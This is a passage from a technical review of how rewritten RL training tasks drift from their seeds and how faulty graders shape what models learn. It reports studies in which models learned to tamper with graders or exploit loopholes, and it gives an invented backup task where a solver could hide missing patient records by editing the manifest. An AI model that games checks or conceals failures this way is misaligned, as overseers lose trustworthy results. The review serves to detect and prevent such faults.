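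This fault arises naturally because programmers who fix a bug often write tests for their particular fix, whose names and behaviour they know. A later solver may have only the bug report. If the tests call a function by a name that first appeared in the fix, a correct solution that uses another name will fail, as `counts.json` did.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can conceal this kind of fault. A model that remembers the original fix may also remember the names the tests require, and so pass a task that a solver working only from the description could fail.

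OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't estimate how often human-made tasks are faulty in general. Such a sample will contain many graders that reject correct work and few that accept bad work, because models pass when a grader accepts bad work. *Veritas* found more leniency than strictness in official graders. A developer who investigates only failed tasks will therefore tend to find hidden requirements and miss the requirements that no check enforces, so an audit also needs a sample of the tasks that solvers pass.

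## What training on drifted tasks does to a model

Training on a task that no attempt can pass mostly wastes computing time. But if a task rewards the wrong attempts, training on it changes how the model behaves. The size of the change depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### From rewards to updates

*VeriEvol* and *BenchEvolver* both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets an *advantage* of

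$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a larger effect. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

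Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an unsolvable task with a sound grader. All eight get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing.

In eight attempts at an ambiguous task like the fog bank problem, a model might use the answer key's reading four times and the other reading four times. The rewards then have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for attempts that match the key and −1 for the rest. The reasoning may be flawless in all eight. Because the attempts differ only in their reading, the model learns to guess which reading the key uses.

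Now suppose that a task is unsolvable as stated, but its grader has a loophole that one attempt finds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, which gives

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

This task reinforces only the loophole, which gets a large advantage because it is rare. A single honest solution among eight attempts at a sound but difficult task would get the same advantage of 2.65. In that case the large advantage would be useful, because the model should learn from the solution.

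Once seven of the eight attempts use the loophole, each of them gets an advantage of 0.38, and the attempt that doesn't use it gets −2.65. When all eight use it, every advantage is 0 again. The task then stops reinforcing the loophole, but it doesn't reverse what the model has learned.

*T1* makes only one attempt per task, so it has no group of attempts to compare and instead uses a *critic*, a second model that predicts the reward. A hidden requirement still does harm, because an agent that misses it loses reward. Since *T1* gives credit for each check that passes, even an impossible task can reinforce some attempts over others.

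### Scores after training on rewritten tasks

In *VeriEvol*, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same fine-tuned model separately on three sets of questions. Before this training, the model averaged 54.73 on five visual-maths benchmarks. Training on the original seed questions raised the average to 55.24. Rewritten questions with unchecked answers raised it to 57.06, and rewritten questions with answers that had survived the pipeline's attempts to refute them raised it to 59.12. The rewritten questions added 1.82 points over the seeds, and checking the answers added another 2.06.

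Each run used a single random seed. Li and colleagues say the comparison had a fixed budget of 130,000 questions, but they also say they lacked the resources to test the checker on equal amounts of data. In their scaling test, increasing the checked questions from 100,000 to 130,000 raised the average from 57.60 to 59.12. If the unchecked set was smaller by a similar amount, size alone could explain most of the 2.06-point difference.

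The 1.82-point gain may not all come from difficulty either. During training, the model earned a higher average reward on the rewritten questions (about 0.43) than on the seeds (about 0.35), which is odd if the rewrites are harder. Li and colleagues think the difficulty of the rewrites was better suited to learning. But they also consider the answers in their seed collections too unreliable for reinforcement learning. If the seed run used those answers, it may have penalised correct attempts, and part of the gain would come from replacing bad answers.

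The *BenchEvolver* team used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, as both the rewriter and the model in training. They started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems and rewrote only those that the model had solved in all five initial attempts. This gave them 586 evolved problems from 404 seeds. They then trained the model on the seeds, on the evolved problems, or on both, and tested it on three held-out sets (figures are the percentage of attempts that pass):

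| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Problems evolved by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| 880 seeds | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| 586 evolved | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

On the two public sets, training on the mixture raised scores by 8.7 and 8.3 points, compared with 5.1 and 6.2 for the seeds alone. The evolved problems alone also beat the seeds, with a third fewer problems. These results are encouraging, but the mixture's lead over the seeds is about three problems out of 80 and two out of 96. The scores are averages of two runs, taken at whichever checkpoint did best on each test set.

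The evolved problems probably helped because they gave the model more to learn from. The model had solved at least 404 of the 880 seeds five times out of five, so many groups of attempts at them would have had all-zero advantages. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of any faulty problems, because none of the three runs repaired or removed them.

### Errors that cancel out

No published study seems to isolate the effect of drift caused by rewriting. Researchers would need to train on two equally hard sets of rewrites of the same seeds, with the faults repaired in only one set. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors published up to September 2026 and describes no such experiment. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who deliberately damaged answer keys or graders, or repaired faulty ones.

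Purely random errors are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a share *b* of right ones, whatever they contain. A right attempt then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect grader, shrinks to

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones, *J* is 0.7, so the model should still improve, but more slowly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow training while *J* is positive, and that training stalls or makes the model worse when *J* is zero or negative. They also found that, at the same *J*, accepting wrong attempts often does more damage than rejecting right ones.

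Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue for tolerating some verifier errors. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short Python exercises with three tests each. Each time an exercise came up, they reversed, with a set probability, every test result for the whole group of attempts. The model's average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 at error rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At an error rate of 40%, the score dropped substantially.

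Reversing the results of a whole group is a fairly mild error because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If it happens 20% of the time, the average advantage keeps the right sign and 60% of its proper size. Reversing individual results 10% of the time did more harm, lowering the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, though with only two runs. The formula for advantages suggests why. Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail and all eight attempts in a group fail. If an error turns one failure into a pass, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 when it should get 0. If the error reverses all eight results, every advantage is still 0.

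Some models tolerate far fewer reward errors than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

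Higher benchmark scores after training on rewritten tasks are also only weak evidence that the tasks were sound, because scores can rise even with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, there is little evidence of tolerance in other model families.

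### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Errors in rewritten tasks don't usually cancel out in this way. If a rewrite has the wrong answer key, every attempt at the task is graded against that wrong key. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments don't model such persistent errors.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested persistent errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys were wrong answers the model had produced itself. An earlier study had used the same data and found that a model trained entirely on "incorrect" keys scored within 5% on MATH-500 of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys and removed 16.4% of them, mainly because they were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program hadn't recognised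 that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

With the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With every key wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. It also solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts at each. Five modified training methods, including some designed to correct for faulty rewards, did not make up for the errors when half the keys were wrong.

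This experiment is the closest to a system like DéjàQ, in which the model in training also writes the new answer keys. The model already tends to give its own wrong answers, so when one becomes the key, its attempts will often match it and earn reward. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss of accuracy to such a loop, in which training reinforces the model's existing mistakes. A random wrong answer would rarely match any attempt, so the model would usually learn nothing from it.

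The results also make the benefit of *VeriEvol*'s answer checks more plausible. If training on wrong answer keys lowered scores on image questions as much as it did in Zhu and Kang's experiments, a gain of about 2 points would be consistent with somewhat more than one in ten unchecked keys being wrong. This comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ.

Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors in tasks where the model turns a question into a database query. Such errors are common because everyday language is ambiguous and the right query depends on what is in the database. Rewritten tasks can have a similar problem when an added assumption depends on one reading of a word. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of the 600 examples they took from a widely used collection. Across five models, training on the original versions gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the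 corrected ones. Although people had written the faulty examples, this result is probably the best available guide to how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on tasks whose answers don't match their instructions.

### Errors with a pattern

An error can do more damage if the model can learn what triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every answer, so they could add faults to the grader and still measure the models' true accuracy. With a fault-free grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

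Random grading errors slowed training, but it usually ended at a similar level. Egashira and colleagues then made the grader accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the model learned to start with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi give its accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the clean run. When the word often appears alongside code, the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

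To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*. They take the set *S*ₜ of responses that contain the trigger and average the advantages *A*\* that a perfect grader would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

If responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, *C* is positive, and rewarding the trigger usually stops progress early without ruining the model. If they tend to be worse, *C* is negative. Rewarding a common trigger then makes the model collapse, but a rare one tends to disappear during training before it does much harm.

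The grader's error rate alone doesn't predict how well training goes. Egashira and colleagues tested a grader that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the model stopped improving early. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse. They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

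Wrong rejections did less damage when they followed a pattern, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to write answers whose language the identification program misidentified. Both then got better at the arithmetic. A hidden requirement shared by many rewritten tasks could have a similar effect. If every grader accepted only dates with the day first, the model could learn to write all dates that way, even though no instruction had asked for it.

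Rewriting pipelines are likely to produce patterns like this because one model writes thousands of tasks using a limited set of operators and prompts. If many of the lenient graders that Yao and colleagues found check only that a report contains certain lines, a model could earn reward from all of them with one habit. The same number of unrelated faults would be harder to exploit.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that scattered faults can be fairly harmless. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests let through many wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out exercises, the model trained with the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind the model trained with the larger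 set, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75.

These errors persisted because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. An audit of all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs found that about 48% had real bugs. The rest failed the larger test set for other reasons, such as faults in that set. But the share of wrong programs that earned reward didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. The mistakes were also specific to individual exercises, so there was probably no general trick to learn.

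The result covers only small models, short exercises and 400 training steps, and larger models might find patterns that the small ones missed. Zhang also tested a way to find the weak graders before training with little compute. It samples 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. These counts predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer who rewrites tasks could do the same, but would need a second, stronger grader for at least a sample of the tasks.

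### When the only reward is for cheating

An unsolvable task is harmless only while every attempt fails. Direct studies of training on unanswerable questions are hard to find, but Zhu and Kang came close by replacing the answer keys with random ones, so that reasoning could not lead to the expected answer. Training left the model's accuracy 6.7 to 27.8% lower than before. The likely cause is that a few attempts matched a random key by luck, and training reinforced whatever had produced those matches.

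Ordinary grading also discourages a model from reporting that a question has no answer. If seven attempts correctly report that the question is impossible and one guesses the number in the key, the guess gets +2.65 and each honest response gets −0.38, which would teach the model to answer anyway. Li, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Questioning the Questions* by rewarding the response "invalid" on flawed questions, but developers must first know which questions are flawed.

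Models also learn to cheat more easily when honest solutions earn little reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) in which a model could interfere with the program that graded its code. Its early attempts to cheat failed and it went back to solving tasks normally, but it later tried again and succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct. The model learned to cheat most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. Tasks rewritten many times, such as those from RST's last rounds, can have this effect even when they are sound, because models so rarely solve them.

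A model's earlier training also matters. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who first trained six models to imitate worked examples, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. A pipeline that trains a model to imitate successful attempts before reinforcement learning could therefore pass on exploits from a few faulty tasks.

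A model that learns to hack its training tasks may become broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaves badly in situations unrelated to the original exploit. As evidence, Zhang cites November 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on how reward hacking learned in production training environments generalises. Zhang also suggests that this effect depends on the behaviour being recognisable as cheating, unlike writing an honest program that happens to pass a weak test. If so, ambiguous tasks and incomplete tests should carry less of this risk than an impossible task with a loophole, where a model may have to cheat knowingly to earn any reward.

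Mixing in sound tasks may limit the damage without removing the bad behavior. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty grader and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect grader once every ten steps was mostly enough when the fault had only stopped the model from improving. When the fault had caused a collapse, they needed it every other step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The perfect grader didn't penalize the trigger, and the faulty one still guaranteed a reward for it.

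## Must a rewritten task still test what its seed tested?

A rewritten task can be solvable, clearly worded and fairly graded, and still train something nobody chose. How much this matters depends on what the developer thinks a seed is for.

One view is that a seed only supplies a working environment and an idea, so a rewrite succeeds if it is valid, hard and new, whatever the seed tested. Liu and colleagues let their agents "completely change" the seed's sample question, and Evol-Instruct's in-breadth prompt is designed to replace the task. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal task as a sequence of situations, each paired with a skill. Each rewrite lengthens the sequence or replaces a situation or a skill, and the process runs for up to 15 generations. Two models trained on the resulting tasks gained 14.4 and 18.0 points on Terminal-Bench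 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work.

This view fits many seeds well. RST's seeds came from a dataset built on records of real terminal sessions, so probably nobody picked each one to teach a particular skill.

The other answer is yes, because a seed records a person's choice of which skill to practise and what a solver may do to succeed. If rewriting loses that choice, the rewriting model sets the curriculum. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a pipeline for programming problems that follows this view. Experts with at least eight years of competitive programming experience curate the strategies for changing a problem, and each strategy must leave the main solution unchanged.

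Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) needed the same strictness for their benchmark in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* They pair problems that differ in one detail, such as colouring a network with two colours, which has a fast algorithm, or with three, which has no known fast algorithm. A rewrite that turned one problem into the other would ruin the comparison, so they run the seed's reference solver on the examples in every rewrite, for up to ten rewrites in a row. People compared 480 rewrites with their seeds and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful. At that rate, roughly 70 of the rewrites that nobody compared would also be unfaithful.

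That is a low rate, but the strictness limits how much harder a problem can get. Sometimes the shortcut models use is the task itself, so no rewording can remove it. Sayeedi and colleagues call this a "structural floor", and in those cases their pipeline searches for harder test inputs.

### How far RST's tasks moved

RST prompts the model to keep the original task recognisable and preserve the seed's main workflow. But from round 2 onwards, the "seed" in these prompts is the task from the previous round, so in round 15 the model is asked to preserve the round-14 version.

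Li and colleagues count 363 of the 639 original seeds as represented in round 1. Of those, 98.3% still had descendants in round 2, and 60.1%, or 218, in round 15. By then the task set had lost anything that only the other 145 seeds tested, though these figures don't show that any individual task drifted from its seed.

The instructions' vocabulary also became less like that of three benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two collections use each word at the same rate and rises as their usage differs. Between rounds 1 and 15, it rose from 0.358 to 0.433 for Terminal-Bench 2, from 0.331 to 0.406 for Terminal-Bench Hard and from 0.441 to 0.485 for Long-Horizon Terminal Bench. They reasonably take this as evidence that the tasks weren't converging on the benchmarks. However, these divergences don't measure distance from the seeds, and part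 of the rise could come from extra requirements about configuration files and reports.

Tasks are grouped by "ancestral" domain, the subject domain of the original seed they descend from, so a database exercise that had turned into log analysis would still count as database work. The mix of these domains hardly changed. Its evenness, on a scale where 1 means equal shares, went from 0.821 in the seeds to 0.817 in round 15. This measure depends on which seeds still have descendants, and the pipeline helps keep the mix even by normally taking at most 160 of each round's 1,000 parents from any one category.

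New labels would still be too broad to show what the designer intended. "Build & Compile" covers both a task that rewards repairing a program and one that rewards deleting the part that won't compile.

A large change in wording doesn't show that a task tests a different skill. Fan and colleagues compared each generation with its seed, and at their two stronger settings the instructions changed by 95 to 100%, counted in tokens. But reviewers of Sayeedi and colleagues' rewrites gave top marks to those that departed substantially from the seed while remaining faithful to it. Experts who reviewed *BenchEvolver*'s problems found new categories of algorithm in nearly every lineage, which is better evidence of a change in skill.

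### A hard problem as a specification

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues take a position between the two views and define much more precisely what a rewrite should keep. Even if the model never solves a problem, a correct solution shows which steps the model can't yet carry out or combine. Lu and colleagues call these steps, and the way they fit together, the problem's *reasoning blueprint*. They use the hard problem as a specification and aim to create new problems that need the same blueprint but are easier to learn from.

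This only makes sense if the blueprint depends on the problem and not on who solved it. Forty-three hard seeds had solutions from at least two models, and for 90.7% of those seeds the solutions gave the same or compatible blueprints. That is encouraging, although seeds that two models can solve may be the ones with an obvious method.

Their method takes a seed apart and builds a new problem on the same pattern:

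1. A strong model solves the seed and breaks it into two or three easier subproblems, which it can break down further, to a depth of three.
2. Weaker models attempt the seed with the solved subproblems as examples. If none of them improves, the pipeline rejects the breakdown.
3. The strong model writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems.
4. It combines these into larger problems, following the way the original parts formed the seed.
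5. The pipeline keeps a problem if the model in training solves it between one and seven times out of eight, with at least one correct attempt that finishes within the token limit.

The second step tests by experiment whether the parts are relevant to the seed. In one trial it rejected 16 of 22 breakdowns whose answers had all passed verification.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues gave a strong model the seed with its solution and directly requested novel problems that test the same skills. GPT-5.6 then scored 300 maths problems and 100 finance problems from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. It used two five-point scales:

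| Score | Preservation of the blueprint | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overlaps only in topic or on the surface | A duplicate or paraphrase |
| 3 | Needs a meaningful part of the core steps, but an important one is missing or changed | A meaningful variation on much the same setup |
| 5 | Clearly needs the same steps, combined in the same way | A clearly new construction |

In maths, 19.7% of the *MagicBeanStalk* problems scored at least 4 on both scales (blueprint preservation and novelty), compared with 3.0% of those produced by direct rewriting. In finance, the figures were 86.0% and 17.0%. The two methods preserved the maths blueprints about equally well, so the gap in maths comes from novelty. Direct rewriting often produced shallow variants, such as the same problem with different numbers or a new story.

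*MagicBeanStalk* also produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of the seeds that gpt-oss-120b had initially failed to solve, compared with 43.8% for direct rewriting. "Usable" refers only to the fifth step above. The judge's scores did not affect which problems were chosen for training, so problems that had lost the blueprint could still be included.

### Preservation against novelty

A model can get a perfect preservation score by copying the seed, and a perfect novelty score by ignoring it. Lu and colleagues' test on 64 seeds shows how hard it is to do well on both. The table gives the number of seeds with a problem that scored at least 3 on each scale, had a suitable solve rate, or managed all of these at once:

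| | Preserved | Novel | Suitable solve rate | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one problem per seed | 48 | 17 | 32 | 3 |
| Direct, about six per seed | 61 | 29 | 56 | 13 |
| *MagicBeanStalk*, one per seed | 52 | 45 | 48 | 28 |

If the three properties were independent, the first row should contain

$$64 \times \frac{48}{64} \times \frac{17}{64} \times \frac{32}{64} \approx 6.4$$

problems with all three, about twice as many as it does. The same calculation for *MagicBeanStalk* gives 27.4, almost exactly the 28 observed. So in direct rewriting the properties seem to work against one another, though with counts this small the shortfall could be chance. Writing six times as many problems helped, but more than half of the seeds still had no novel one.

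*InfoSynth* (2026) reports that filtering generated coding problems for novelty and diversity left easier problems, because the generator struggled to write hard ones that weren't conceptually close to the seeds. Most pipelines reject both near-duplicates and easy tasks, so they may favour rewrites that no longer test the seed's skill, unless another check requires them to.

The training results don't show how much it helps to preserve what a seed tested. In a matched comparison on four maths competitions, gpt-oss-120b averaged 65.3 after training on the seeds, 63.9 after training on direct rewrites and 69.2 after training on *MagicBeanStalk* problems. Both kinds of rewrite preserved the blueprint about equally well, so the difference between them is better evidence that novelty helps than that fidelity does.

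Lu and colleagues also retested the trained models on the original hard seeds. This is a sensible check of fidelity, because training on the new problems should help with the seeds if they exercise the same skill. The model solved 23.2% of the seeds after training on direct rewrites and 25.0% after *MagicBeanStalk*, compared with 9.5% when it tried again without training. But they don't report retesting a model trained on equally good problems from unrelated seeds, and that model might have improved just as much.

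### A lineage that loses its purpose

A blueprint covers reasoning, which is most of what the designer of a maths problem cares about. In a terminal task, the designer may also care what the solver does to other people's files. Consider this invented lineage, which starts with a clinic whose backup script skips some patient records:

| Task | What the solver must do | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
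| Seed | Fix the script so that it backs up every record | Restores the backup and compares every record with a private copy |
| Rewrite 1 | Also check the backup against a supplied manifest, which lists every record and a code computed from its contents | The same, plus the result of the solver's check |
| Rewrite 2 | Do this for a much larger set of records | Compares the backup with the manifest, because restoring everything takes too long |
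| Rewrite 3 | Also update the manifest, because some records have new names | The backup and the manifest agree |
| Rewrite 4 | Also handle some locked records, and write a report showing no differences | The backup, the manifest and the report agree |

The reference solution for the last task unlocks the records and backs them up. It passes, the instruction has no hidden requirements, and the grader checks that the backup and manifest match, as instructed. But a solver can also earn full reward by leaving the locked records out of the backup and deleting their lines from the manifest, because the two then match. A solver that can't unlock the records and honestly reports this fails.

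The clinic wanted to be able to recover its records, but the last task rewards the solver for hiding that it can't. This happens because the grader compares the backup with the manifest instead of restoring it, and the solver can edit the manifest. Either rewrite would be acceptable without the other.

### What a fidelity test would need

To catch this, a developer first needs a written statement of intent. For the clinic, it might be "If the records are lost, the backup can restore all of them, and somebody learns of any record it doesn't contain." The statement should cover the skill being tested, the intended outcome, the conduct the designer would not accept, and what a rewrite may change.

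RST's plan does some of this, but a model writes a new plan in every round, inferring it from the parent's files. A person could instead write one statement per seed, which every descendant would inherit unchanged. At ten minutes each, writing statements for 639 seeds would take about 107 hours, and reading all 37,484 tasks would take about 6,250. The writer may find that some seeds have no purpose beyond general practice, and it is fine to treat those as starting points.

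The developer also has to compare each descendant with the seed as well as with its parent. Small losses compound just as small error rates do, so every comparison between parent and child can look good even when little of the seed's purpose is left. RST already records each task's original seed, which makes this comparison possible. The useful test, from Lu and colleagues' preservation scale, is whether solving the new task *requires* what the seed required. A judge that compared topics would pass all five of the clinic's tasks, because they are all about backups.

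Finally, the test needs a solution that violates the seed's intent, adapted to each descendant. If a descendant's grader accepts it, the reward no longer depends on the seed's purpose. In the clinic lineage, this solution omits a record and removes any mention of it. The seed's grader rejects it, but the last descendant's grader accepts it. An ordinary negative test would miss this problem, because a wrong answer based only on the last instruction would probably be a manifest that disagrees with the backup, and the grader correctly rejects that.

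*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) documents real cases of this kind. A model earned reward for programs that satisfied a formal specification. Some specifications were too weak to define the intended task, and others came with a helper function that the model could return. The grader correctly accepted these programs as meeting their specifications, but the model had not written the intended algorithm.

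Existing pipelines do parts of this. Sayeedi and colleagues come closest to comparing rewritten tasks with their seeds, but their check depends on the correct answers staying the same. Lu and colleagues extract a blueprint and judge problems against it, though only for a sample. Fan and colleagues measure change from the seed only in text, files and tests, and their standard negative test is an empty solution.

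In *EvoMCP*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) explicitly state a purpose for each new task but don't take it from the seed. They fine-tune a model to use software tools, study where it fails, and choose a behaviour to teach. They then adapt seeds that can support that behaviour, specify which requirements to keep, and test the grader with cases it should accept and cases it should reject.

To test the grader alone, *Gaia2* (2026) describes altering the reference actions in ways known to keep or break their validity, similar to the damaged and alternative results in *UI-Mate*. These tests use the current task as the standard, so they would need the seed's statement of intent to detect drift. DéjàQ returns to clean seeds, which keeps the original problems in the training mix, but it doesn't check any descendant against them. None of these pipelines combines a fixed statement of intent, a comparison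 with the original seed and a solution written to violate that intent.

A rewrite that fails such a test may still be a good task. The developer can give it a new statement of intent and treat it as a new seed, but a person should first decide that the new purpose is worth training for.
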